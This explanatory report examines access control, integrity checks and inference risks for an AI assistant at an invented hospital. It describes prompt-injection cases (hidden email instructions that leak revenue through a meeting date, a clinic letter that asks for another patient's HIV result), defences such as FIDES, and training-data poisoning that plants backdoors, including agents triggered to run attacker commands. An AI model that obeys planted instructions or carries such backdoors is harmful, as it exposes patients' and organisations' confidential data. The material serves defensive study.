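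| Can organisations publish enough for outsiders to judge? | Yes, on a standard form | Not by publishing more text | Only in part, because the most useful details may help attackers |

A good test case among the technical families is the claim in RAND's baseline list that dividing a network into separate segments limits exposure to membership inference. This may help against an intruder who has broken into the network, but not against someone with a valid account. Someone who holds the baseline view would add a more specific entry, while someone who holds the attacker view would want to see the attack tried, especially since RAND's 2024 report rates defences specific to AI as less reliable than most of its other measures.

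Breach counts may not settle the second question for everyone. Angst and colleagues report that security spending reduced breaches only at hospitals they classed as substantive adopters, which fits the signal view. But several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A low count could therefore mean that a company has good defences or that nobody noticed the attackers.

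The baseline and signal views differ less on audits than they seem to. Meyer and Rowan describe inspections so vague that they do little to control the work. But Angst and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Levin, which found that US hospitals facing active inspection and enforcement were more likely to adopt quality management programmes substantively. People on both sides could accept that strict inspection works and still disagree about how often audits are strict.

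The attacker view is the hardest to support with published information, because the details that would make an entry meaningful, such as how the defence works and where testers got through, would also help a thief. At level 4, RAND wants companies to designate details of their weight security as sensitive. Companies could still publish their target level and the testers' names, but outsiders would have to trust someone else's interpretation of the results.

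## Does access control hold when a model reads on a user's behalf?

Computer scientists have had a theory of access control since the early 1970s. It depends on the system correctly identifying who is requesting what. An AI assistant can undermine that condition even when no one breaks a rule, because the assistant makes the requests for the user.

### The access matrix

Lampson's *Protection* (1971) described an idealised system general enough to cover almost every protection scheme then in use. In today's notation, it has subjects (users and programs), objects (files, records, other programs) and rights, such as "read" and "write". Lampson called subjects "domains" and rights "access attributes". A matrix M has a row for each subject and a column for each object, and the cell M[s, o] contains the rights that subject s has over object o. The system lets s read o only if "read" is in M[s,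 o].

A full table for a hospital with 3,000 staff and 500,000 records would have 1.5 billion cells, nearly all of them empty, so systems usually store only the filled cells, by column or by row. An access control list is a column, kept with the record, that lists everyone who may use the record and how. A capability is one filled cell from a row, which the subject holds as an unforgeable token for a particular object. Access control lists make it easy to find out who can open a record, while capabilities make it easy to find out what a program can access.

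Administrators also compress the table with rules. In role-based access control, they give rights to roles and then assign people to the roles. Fifteen roles and ten types of record need only 150 cells, plus a list of who has which role. Attribute-based access control uses rules about the person, the record and the situation, such as "a nurse may read a record while the patient is on that nurse's ward". Nobody has to edit permissions when a patient moves, but if the ward list is a day out of date, access depends on where patients were the day before. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from NIST, lists one attribute-based standard as suitable for AI agents.

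Someone must be able to change the access matrix, and a series of permitted changes may give a person a right that nobody meant them to have. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes a model in which a command tests whether certain rights are in certain cells and then makes changes, such as adding a right or creating a file. The paper proves that no algorithm can decide in advance, for every set of commands and every starting matrix, whether a right can leak into a cell that did not have it.

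The proof builds a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer, inside the matrix. Each subject stands for one square of the machine's tape, the rights stand for the symbols on it, and the commands carry out the machine's moves. One right appears only if the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can predict for every machine whether it will.

The question is decidable if each command makes only one change, but then no command can both create a file and record its owner. Harrison and colleagues called such systems "not terribly realistic". The question is also decidable if no command can create anything, although the check may take impractically long. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found and repaired a mistake in the proof for single-change commands, but the general result stands.

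A hospital could still prove that its own system is safe, since the theorem only rules out a method that works for all systems. But a printed matrix shows the rights on a single day, so anyone relying on it also needs to know who can change those rights.

### The hospital's matrix

Here is a simplified matrix for the invented hospital. The last row is the service account, the login that the assistant's software uses to reach the hospital's other systems.

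| | Ward records | Psychiatric notes | Laboratory results | Assistant | Assistant's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward nurse | read, write | none | read | ask | none |
| Physiotherapist | read | none | none | ask | none |
| Psychiatrist | read | read, write | read | ask | none |
| Security officer | none | none | none | none | read |
| Service account | read | read | read | n/a | write |

The nurse's cell for psychiatric notes is empty, but the nurse is allowed to ask the assistant, and the service account is allowed to read the notes. Suppose the nurse asks why a patient is taking lithium. The software searches everything the service account can read, finds the psychiatrist's explanation and gives it to the model, which includes it in the answer. The record system checks the service account's row and correctly allows the read.

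Lampson's system attaches the sender's identity to every message between programs, so nobody can forge it. In the hospital's case, the identity is genuine, but it is the assistant's, not the nurse's. Harrison and colleagues had a similar example, in which one subject reads a file "indirectly" through another that has the right to read it. They modelled this as a right that appears in the reader's cell and immediately disappears, which counts as a leak under their definition.

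The log has the same problem, because the security officer can read retrieved psychiatric notes there without having any right to the originals.

Line 1 of the hospital's inventory, "role-based access control for all staff accounts", is still true. The service account is not a staff account.

This kind of exposure also happens in real systems. *Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 news report that customers of Microsoft's Copilot had discovered it could let them read personnel documents and chief executives' emails.

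### Checking the asker's rights

The most direct fix is to search only the records the nurse may read. When the software indexes a record, it attaches the record's access list to each passage. When the nurse asks a question, the assistant passes the nurse's identity to the search, which skips every passage the nurse could not open directly.

This has to happen before any text reaches the model. Once a psychiatric note is in the prompt, the hospital can only instruct the model not to mention it, or scan the answer for forbidden material. Bhatt and colleagues argue that such defences work only some of the time. Output filters generally lack information about who may see what, and they miss information that the model has reworded or disguised.

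The attached lists need regular updates. If a nurse leaves a ward in March and the index does not pick up the change until April, the assistant will keep answering the nurse's questions about that ward's patients until then. Stored answers can have the same fault. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in their survey of recent research, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, that a saved result may remain after someone has lost access to its source.

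Conversations with several people need a stricter rule. Bhatt and colleagues propose that the assistant use only material that every participant may read. If a nurse and a psychiatrist shared a chat, the assistant would answer from ward records and laboratory results but leave out the psychiatric notes, even though the psychiatrist could consult them when working alone.

The rule also covers anyone who will receive the output, and Bhatt and colleagues show why with an email attack. Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting and includes a hidden instruction for her assistant to look up the revenue of Project X in millions and propose the matching day of the month. When Alice asks her assistant to draft a reply, it searches her mailbox, finds a revenue of $7 million, and suggests 7 May. She notices nothing odd in the draft and sends it, which reveals the revenue to Bob.

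Filtering by Alice's rights would not have helped, because she is allowed to see the figure. Software also could not reliably recognise the request as malicious, since her manager might ask for the same number. The request is an attack because Bob is not allowed to have the answer. Under the intersection rule, the assistant checks Bob's rights too. If Alice is reviewing the drafts, it asks for her explicit consent before using the figure, and if it sends emails without review, it leaves the figure out.

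Bhatt and colleagues demonstrate the attack but do not measure how often it works or how much the rule reduces usefulness. The reduction could be large for a hospital. An outside family doctor has no access to its records, so the assistant could not include anything from them in a referral letter unless someone consented each time. Staff who have to approve dozens of these requests a day may stop reading them.

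Checking documents one at a time also misses what they reveal together. A physiotherapist may be allowed to see a patient's transport bookings, appointment times and absences from the ward. An assistant that combines them could reveal weekly visits to a psychiatric clinic. One of the open questions Booth and colleagues list is how to decide whether a user who is allowed to read each document should also be allowed to read the combined answer.

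### Models trained on restricted records

Filtering the search doesn't protect the old discharge letters, because the supplier has already trained the model on them. Its weights store what it learned from them, and weights have no access lists. Attackers can sometimes extract training text by querying a model, and Bhatt and colleagues add that a model may paraphrase restricted material in answer to an ordinary question.

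Bhatt and colleagues therefore apply the same principle to fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller set of documents. A user may query a fine-tuned model only if they may read every document in the set. The model then cannot reveal anything from those documents that the user could not have looked up. They consider differential privacy too weak for this purpose, partly because it normally protects single records, whereas an organisation may need to hide everything a department has written.

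Under this rule, one psychiatric letter in the training set bars every ward nurse from using the model. The developer therefore has to choose between training on more documents and letting more people use the model.

Bhatt and colleagues treat the choice as a problem about graphs. Draw a line from each person to each document that person may read. A permissible model corresponds to a biclique, a group of people and a group of documents in which every person has a line to every document. Finding the biclique with the most lines is computationally hard, so they use a shortcut:

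1. Take each distinct access list in the system as a starting group of people.
2. Collect every document that the whole group may read.
3. Add anyone else who may read all of those documents.
4. Keep the result with the largest product of people and documents.

Suppose the hospital has 10,000 discharge letters and 250 clinical staff. All of them may read 6,000 of the letters. The 50 doctors may read another 3,000, and only the ten psychiatrists among them may read the last 1,000.

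| Model for | People | Letters | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clinical staff | 250 | 6,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Doctors | 50 | 9,000 | 450,000 |
| Psychiatrists | 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

The shortcut selects the model for all clinical staff, which was not trained on the psychiatric letters and may be of little use to the psychiatrists. An administrator who wants a model for the psychiatrists can specify that group instead, and the software then only has to find the letters that all ten of them may read.

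Microsoft offers a version of this method in Copilot Tuning, which lets companies train models on their own documents. Bhatt and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, do not report how many documents or users the company's customers have had to leave out.

Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion by different reasoning in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*. They argue that hiding training data from a model's own users conflicts with making the model useful. They propose either keeping private data out of the training set or showing the outputs only to people authorised to see that data.

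The invented hospital would struggle to apply the rule because it bought its model already trained. It would need the supplier's list of the letters used in training, and would have to match that list to current access rights. A doctor who lost access to one of the letters would also have to lose access to the model. If no fine-tuned model is open to everyone in a conversation, Bhatt and colleagues want the system to fall back on a general public one. The hospital might therefore often be unable to use the training it paid for. They leave access lists that change or contain errors to future work.

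### Agents and the confused deputy

The nurse who asked about lithium meant no harm, but an attacker can exploit a program that has more authority than whoever is directing it. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. The program is the deputy, and the confusion is over whose authority it should use.

The hospital's assistant becomes a deputy of this kind once it can send messages. Suppose an outside clinic sends a letter about a patient, and someone there has hidden instructions in it to fetch another patient's HIV test result and include it in the reply. That person cannot open the laboratory system or send messages from the hospital, but the assistant can do both.

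The classic answer is to replace standing access with capabilities, and *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies this to AI agents. If the assistant has only a token for the current patient's test results, the hidden instructions cannot make it retrieve anyone else's. This works well when the hospital knows beforehand what a task will need, but that often becomes clear only while the agent is working. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can set "least privilege" for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable.

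Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, also at Microsoft, try to control what an agent does with information after reading it. Their system, FIDES, attaches two labels to each piece of data:

- **A confidentiality label** lists who may read the data. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one text, and Ben, Carla and David another, only Ben and Carla may read anything made from both.
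- **An integrity label** marks the data as trusted or untrusted. Anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted.

When the model tries to call a tool, such as the one for sending email, ordinary software checks the labels against fixed rules. It allows a consequential action only if the decision to take it depended on trusted data alone, and it allows information to go only to people on that information's list of readers. The model can't override these checks, so an attacker can't get around them by manipulating the model.

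If these rules were applied crudely, reading one outside letter would make the whole conversation untrusted, and the assistant could take no further consequential action. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text from the main model. It stores the letter under a name such as "letter_1", which the main model can pass to a tool without seeing the contents. If the task requires a summary, a separate model with no tools reads the letter and stores its summary under another name. The main model can also send the separate model a yes-or-no question, which limits an attacker's influence to a single bit.

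Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated settings. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o agents completed without any attack.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no label checks | Ordinary agent, label checks | FIDES, label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
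| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either. The protection against these attacks therefore comes from enforcing the rules. Enforcement also makes the agent less useful, and hiding text recovers only part of that loss. On a simple average of the four settings, the ordinary agent falls from 84% to 42% when the checks are on, and FIDES reaches 50%.

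Many of the remaining failures are by design. In several banking tasks, the user asks the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the rules forbid. Other failures are the model's mistakes, such as mixing up the names of stored texts. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Both models are now old, so current ones would probably do better.

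The count of zero excludes some apparent successes that Costa and colleagues discounted after reviewing them by hand, including attacks that only altered text without changing what the agent did. In a hospital, altered text alone can be dangerous. A planted note could make the assistant tell a nurse the wrong dose without triggering any tool, and FIDES does not check answers to the user.

The result also depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A hospital has no list of which types of data attackers will use, so it would have to label its scanned letters, emails and free-text notes by judgement. If it wrongly marked the clinic's letter as trusted, the rule on consequential actions would not stop the hidden instructions.

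Information can also leak through an agent's choices. If the assistant books a particular service only for patients with a certain diagnosis, anyone who sees the booking learns the diagnosis, even if the booking contains no medical text. Costa and colleagues say that FIDES does not prevent this, because a stricter rule would block too much ordinary work. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) criticises the guarantee as weakest in systems where data can also act as instructions, as it can in language models, because an attacker there can make such leaks efficient.

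An answer normally inherits the restrictions on everything the model read, including material it did not use. Researchers call the excess restrictions "label creep", and some later work tries to reduce it. *Sightline* (2026) presents a method that estimates which inputs affected an output and drops the labels of the rest. On AgentDojo, it removed more label creep than seven other methods, but its lead over the best of them, which removed 38.3%, was not statistically significant. No attack got past the integrity rule, but the method kept the labels of only "almost all" the attack-related data, so the rule's protection, which used to be certain, now depends on the accuracy of the estimate. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists the more basic difficulty of deciding which parts of a model's input to label separately when the model processes them all as one stream.

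Labels like these might catch Bob's trick with the meeting date, since they depend on what the model has read, not on how it words the reply. But if Alice copies the draft into an email herself, the software has no tool call to check.

### Borrowed permissions

An agent also needs a way to show other systems whom it is working for. Many use OAuth, the standard behind the screens where you allow an app to see your calendar. Once the user agrees, a server gives the app a token that specifies what it may do and for how long. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out that this limits the application but does not define the user's own rights. The hospital's assistant could thus hold a valid token for "read records", but the record system would still have to look up which records the nurse may read.

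According to *AI Identity* (2026), when organisations use OAuth for agents without adapting it, the agent either reuses the person's own token or has a permanent key with broad access, like the hospital's service account. If the agent reuses the token, the nurse's actions and the assistant's look the same in the log. Both arrangements make it hard to establish afterwards who was responsible.

Access is even harder to control when a request passes through several agents. The hospital's assistant might pass a request to the laboratory's agent, which passes part of it to an agent at an outside testing company. One extension of OAuth can record who is acting for whom, but *Bounded Agents* (2026) stresses that this record does not reduce the authority passed along the chain. The outside company's agent could end up with as much access as the hospital's. Some newer tokens address this by letting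 each holder add restrictions but never remove them. In April 2026, *AI Identity* found no production-ready standard that let every service in such a chain trace a request back to the person who started it.

Zhou and Zhang add that permission for one step does not imply permission for the next. For example, a doctor's right to read a record does not include sending it to an outside transcription service, yet an agent might use that service because it is the quickest way to finish a task. Permission can also end partway through a task. A message may still be waiting to go out after a doctor has withdrawn approval, and an agent that received part of a task may keep working after the plan has changed. Zhou and Zhang therefore want evaluations to cover the unauthorised actions an agent could still take, as well as those it took during the test.

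NIST wants to demonstrate how existing identity standards could handle some of this. Its concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses and the project is still planned, according to the conference listing for Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The paper excludes systems that only retrieve documents and answer questions from them, so the hospital's search of patient records would be outside the project. The hospital's link to the laboratory might qualify.

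### What "access control matrix in place" establishes

On its own, this entry shows that someone has decided which accounts may do what. It may also mean that software enforces those decisions when people log in and open records themselves. It does not show what people can obtain through the assistant. Google has separate entries for internal access to models and data, users' access to an application, and the permissions of agents. The hospital could meet the first two, and its assistant could still show psychiatric notes to a nurse.

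A reader of the entry should ask three questions:

1. **Whose rights does the software check when the assistant fetches a record?** It should check those of the person asking and of everyone who will see the answer. The hospital can test this in minutes by planting a made-up psychiatric note and asking about it from a nurse's account.
2. **May everyone who can query the model read everything in its fine-tuning data?** The hospital cannot answer without the supplier's records. If the supplier will not provide them, the hospital should assume that the answer is no.
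3. **What can the assistant do after reading text from an outsider, and with whose permissions?** A list of its tools and credentials gives the upper limit. Finding out whether an attacker can reach that limit takes testers who plant hostile letters and try.

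## What can integrity checks show about training data and models?

Access control limits who may change a record, and an integrity check can reveal that someone changed it anyway. The main tools for these checks are cryptographic hashes and digital signatures, which take little computation and very reliably detect changes made after the hash or signature is created.

### Hashes, Merkle trees and signatures

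A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" in a discharge letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as the first, so a matching hash is excellent evidence that a file has not changed.

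Suppose the hospital wants to protect four discharge letters, A, B, C and D. It could keep a list of four hashes, but a Merkle tree reduces them to one:

1. Hash each letter to get *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*.
2. Join *a* and *b* and hash the result to get *ab*. Do the same with *c* and *d* to get *cd*.
3. Join *ab* and *cd* and hash the result to get the root.

A change to any letter changes the root. If an auditor has the root, the hospital can also prove that letter C belongs to the set without handing over the other letters. The auditor needs only C, *d* and *ab*. They hash C to get *c*, combine and hash *c* and *d* to get *cd*, then do the same with *ab* and *cd* to get the root. For 10,000 letters, the proof needs at most 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. If the hospital keeps the whole tree, it can quickly find an altered letter by following the branches that no longer match.

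A hash stored next to a file gives little protection against a deliberate attacker, who can edit the file and then replace the hash. A digital signature makes such a change detectable. The hospital's records manager has a private key, which is kept secret, and a matching public key that anyone may have. Software uses the private key to calculate a signature for the root, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the root. An attacker without the private key cannot produce a valid signature for an altered set. The signature shows that the holder of the key signed exactly these letters, but not that the manager read any of them.

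### Deciding which changes to accept

This works well for an archive, but current patient records change all day, and every legitimate change alters the root. The hospital needs rules for deciding which changes to accept before anyone signs a new root. Computer scientists have two classic models for such rules.

In the 1970s, Kenneth Biba of the American research organisation MITRE designed a security model that gives every user, program and piece of data an integrity level. In the strict version, a program may not read data below its own level or write to data above it, so low-trust data cannot flow into high-trust data. If the hospital's dosing tables have a high level and letters from outside have a low one, the program that updates the tables cannot read the letters. A less strict version lets the program read a letter but then lowers the program's level, so it can no longer write to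 the tables. The integrity labels in FIDES work similarly.

Biba's rules are hard to apply to a language model. Anyone can write on the web, so a model trained on web text would have a very low integrity level, and a hospital following them could never let the model write to a patient's record. Organisations need a way to raise the integrity level of data once someone has checked it.

David Clark and David Wilson proposed a model for protecting data integrity in 1987, using commercial bookkeeping as their example. They required "well-formed transactions", meaning staff can change protected data only through approved programs that keep it consistent. A bookkeeping program, for instance, rejects a debit without a matching credit. They also required separation of duties, so that nobody can complete a sensitive change alone. Data from outside must go through an approved program that either puts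 it into proper form or rejects it.

The hospital's import program might accept a discharge letter only if the patient number exists and a doctor has signed it, and a second employee might have to approve each batch. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend similar rules for companies that develop the most advanced models. They want storage that nobody can overwrite, approval by several people before anyone modifies a dataset, a log of every filter and transformation, and regular re-hashing. They warn that many of their measures slow developers down, which discourages companies from adopting them.

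The Clark-Wilson rules are only as good as the check on incoming data. An import program can easily check a patient number, but it may have no way to detect a false dose in a plausible letter.

### Signed models and records of how they were built

Model signing applies the same techniques to weights. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes software that hashes a model's files, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, can also record the signature in a public log. A user who downloads the model can then check that its files match the manifest and that the signature comes from the right organisation. IBM, for example, tells users of its Granite models to specify the IBM address they expect as the signer. Otherwise, an attacker could alter the model, sign it with another identity and still pass the check.

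Banerjee and Aarne recommend that companies repeat the check regularly after installation, comparing a hash of the model running on their servers with a reference hash, in case someone has swapped the weights. This is much harder during training, because the weights keep changing and there is no fixed reference.

A signature on finished files does not show how they were made. Signed provenance adds a record of the source code, the build system and the other inputs. SLSA, a framework for software supply chains, sets levels for these records. The first build level requires a record, the second requires a hosted build service to sign it, and the third requires protections that stop the people running a build from forging it. A bill of materials is a simpler list of what went into a product, and the CycloneDX format has a version for machine learning. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, a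 company with these lists can find the models that used it.

A malicious release can also have accurate provenance. If an attacker adds harmful code to a project before the official build service runs, the service will include that code in the release and sign an accurate record of the build.

Records of how models were trained are still limited. In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) was still planning to add training data sources to its signature format. Banerjee and Aarne would like developers to keep snapshots of the weights and data at each training step, but they expect this to take too much storage to be practical. Auditors also usually cannot repeat a training run exactly to check whether it produces the same weights. The hospital's supplier could therefore sign both the model and the list of discharge letters without proving that it had trained the model on those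 letters and nothing else.

Many people also run copies of a model that the developer's signature does not cover. Third parties publish quantised copies of popular models, which store the weights with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller computer. Whoever made a copy can sign it, but a dishonest publisher can sign a tampered copy just as easily.

An outsider could settle the matter by repeating the quantisation and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, checked whether 198 of the most downloaded repositories of quantised models on Hugging Face, the most popular site for sharing models, had enough information to do this. None did, and all lacked a record of the build environment, such as the compiler and its settings.

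The problem seems fixable. Liu and Tsai took four repositories that disclosed every input except two settings, worked out those settings, and reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical files on all the platforms they tested, with almost no loss of quality. But an exact match only shows that the weights were quantised as disclosed, so a copy of malicious weights would still pass.

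### How many developers sign

Before dedicated signing tools existed, hardly anyone signed models. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) counted signatures on Hugging Face, where developers could sign each change they made to a repository. In 2023 they signed about 1,240 of 2.02 million changes, and only 296 of those signatures were valid. On Maven Central, a Java software registry that requires signatures, 97.1% of files had one. About a quarter of Maven's signatures also failed verification, nearly always because of a problem with the public key, such as expiry. A failed check alone is therefore weak evidence of tampering, and users who see many false alarms may start to ignore them.

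*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool for signing models in April 2025. Some large publishers have since adopted OpenSSF's signature format. NVIDIA signs every version of the models it hosts in its own catalogue, and Google's model-sharing site, Kaggle, has a prototype that, according to OpenSSF, signs models automatically when their makers upload them. IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore. These examples show that signing is practical for companies of this size, but not how common it is elsewhere or how many users check the signatures.

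### A record poisoned before hashing

If a clerk changes a dose in letter C on Monday and the records manager signs the root on Tuesday, the changed letter will pass every later check. If a doctor notices the error in March and corrects it, the check will fail because the corrected letter doesn't match the signed version.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes one attack that hashing would stop and another that it would not. The first exploits the way publishers distribute large image datasets. Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, many publish only a list of web addresses with captions, and model developers download the images later. By then, some of the domain names have expired and anyone can buy them.

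An attacker in 2023 could have spent $60 to gain control of at least 0.01% of the roughly 400 million images in LAION-400M. Carlini and colleagues bought expired domains from ten datasets. They monitored requests to these domains without serving any images, and counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. In a separate simulation, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, and the resulting model misclassified the targeted image 60% of the time. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out the attack.

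If the publishers had included a hash of each image from the day they indexed it, software could have discarded every image that had since changed, including a great many harmless ones. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of an older dataset with 3.3 million images. Five years later, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. Websites often resize or re-encode images, and any such change produces a new hash. "Perceptual" hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the original's hash.

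Six datasets now come with SHA-256 hashes, and Carlini and colleagues added a checking option to the most popular download tool. Hashes only help if the download software checks them. Two older collections of face images already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each checked them.

The second attack targets Wikipedia. Developers train models on its periodic snapshots, and an outsider can predict roughly when the snapshot program will copy each article. A malicious edit made just before then stays in the snapshot even if volunteers remove it from the website minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of the articles in an English snapshot, although Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing would probably prevent an attack on that scale.

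Hashing a Wikipedia snapshot would only preserve any malicious edits in it. But if Wikipedia waited a day and applied its moderators' corrections before releasing the snapshot, about 90% of malicious edits would be reverted in time, compared with 50% after five minutes.

### How much poison an attacker needs

Until 2025, researchers generally assumed that to poison a model, an attacker had to control a certain percentage of its training data, which would make large models hard to poison because they learn from so much text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a project by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents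 to the training text. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. In this study, the trigger was a particular phrase and the behaviour was producing gibberish.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

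The hospital's supplier trained an existing model further on a much smaller collection. Souly and colleagues also tested this kind of training, using a model with 8 billion weights and a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success, which again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The supplier therefore could not count on many clean letters to dilute a few poisoned ones.

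The figure of 250 documents comes from a test of a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, so it does not show that a few hundred documents can make any model do anything. In a related test, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this with a more dangerous behaviour, a backdoor meant to make an agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They poisoned only the first stage of training, then used clean data to turn the models into agents. The models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, and 0.1% of the training text was poison.

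When the trigger was ordinary-looking text in the user's own request, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. When the trigger was a rare string planted in other material, the figure was 10.5%. Hu and colleagues also tested the rare string with far fewer documents, 2,500, and the figure fell to 1.4% in a single training run. That was still ten times as many documents as in the gibberish experiment, which produced a much stronger result.

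Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied whether planted text would reach a training set. They examined about 182,000 web pages from a public crawl, found comment sections on 3.4% of them, and simulated planting comments there without posting any. When the pages were converted to plain text, 71.9% of the planted comments survived. Standard language and quality filters then let through 5.5% of those that survived. Multiplying the three percentages gives a success rate of 0.13% per page, so an attacker would need to try nearly 200,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training set. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting.

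The two 2026 studies had conflicting results on model size. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable, with attack success rising from 13.1% for the smallest to 92.7% for the largest. Graf and colleagues trained models to favour one company over a rival, and found that clean training afterwards removed more of the bias from larger models. The smallest kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million weights kept less than 15%. A learned preference and a fixed command may well respond differently to later training. All of these models were much smaller than today's leading ones, so it is unclear which pattern would hold for those.

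### Looking for poison in the data and the model

Hashes cannot detect poisoned data that was there from the start, so developers need other methods. One is to vet the sources, preferring trusted publishers to anonymous web text and recording where each document came from. This would exclude most planted comments, but not a malicious edit to Wikipedia, which many developers trust, or the clerk's false dose, which came from inside the hospital.

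People can also audit the data by reading a sample. If 250 of the hospital's 10,000 letters were poisoned, a random sample of 300 would almost certainly include at least one. If only ten were poisoned, the same sample would miss all of them about 74% of the time. The auditor must also recognise a false letter, perhaps by comparing it with the patient's chart. When a model is trained on trillions of words, people can't read a large enough sample to be useful.

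Developers of large models therefore rely on automatic filters, which have to be extremely accurate. Suppose a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents. An attacker who needs 250 to get through can plant 250,000. At the average length Souly and colleagues used, these would total 420 million tokens (words or parts of words), or about 0.0004% of the 100 trillion that Banerjee and Aarne assume for a very large model. Banerjee and Aarne make the same argument with a slightly lower count. The argument assumes that 250 documents would be enough for a model hundreds of times larger than any Souly and colleagues tested. A filter this strict would probably also remove a lot of good text.

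Banerjee and Aarne suggest testing filters by planting known bad samples and checking that the filters remove them. They also want companies to keep their filters secret, since an attacker who can study one can write text that passes it. Common quality filters offer little protection because they look for bad writing. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with natural ones.

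Outlier screening looks for documents that differ statistically from the rest. It would probably catch many documents from the gibberish experiment, which end in hundreds of random tokens. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison was ordinary prose in the style of technical documents, and they expect screening to find little unusual in it. Banerjee and Aarne cite another technique, Phantom Transfer, whose poisoned data escaped detection even when the defenders knew what the attack targeted.

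The last option is to test the finished model for backdoors. Testers can run many prompts and look for strange behaviour, but they will see it only if they happen to use the trigger. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never issued the command. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models also averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one, so a good test score is no evidence that a model has no backdoor.

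Because of these gaps, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what an agent does. Whatever the trigger, the agent eventually has to run a command, and other software can block that command or ask a person to approve it first. The hospital could protect its laboratory system this way, but, like FIDES, this approach would not protect the wording of the assistant's answers.

### A version of line 3 that someone could check

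Some organisations write "data integrity verified" in their inventories, which many readers will take to mean that the data is correct. Line 3 of the hospital's inventory, "integrity checks on training data and model files", is more modest but still leaves out what the checks compare and since when. A more useful entry might be:

> Every night, software checks both the 10,000 discharge letters we gave our supplier and the model files on our servers against hashes that the records manager signed on 3 March. It alerts the security team to any difference. Nobody has checked the letters for false or planted content.

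An auditor could test this by altering a copy of one letter and waiting for the alert. If the alert arrives, and the private key and checking software are secure, a reader can be confident that nobody has altered the stored letters or model files since 3 March without the hospital noticing. After a break-in, the hospital could also tell which of these files the intruder changed.

The entry would not show that the letters were accurate on 3 March, or that the supplier trained the model only on them. It would also provide no information about the original model's web training text, which the hospital has never seen. Neither version covers the retrieval store.

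## How well can outsiders be kept from inferring data or copying a model?

Access control and integrity checks don't help if an attacker can work out a secret from answers they are allowed to see. Statisticians faced this problem long before language models existed, because hospitals and census offices publish counts drawn from confidential records.

### Counts that expose one patient

Suppose the hospital lets researchers ask for counts but never shows them a record. A researcher asks how many current patients have HIV and gets 13. The researcher then asks the same question but leaves out anyone born on 2 June 1961, and gets 12. If only one patient was born on that day, the researcher now knows that this patient has HIV. A rule against releasing counts below ten would not have prevented this, because both counts are above ten.

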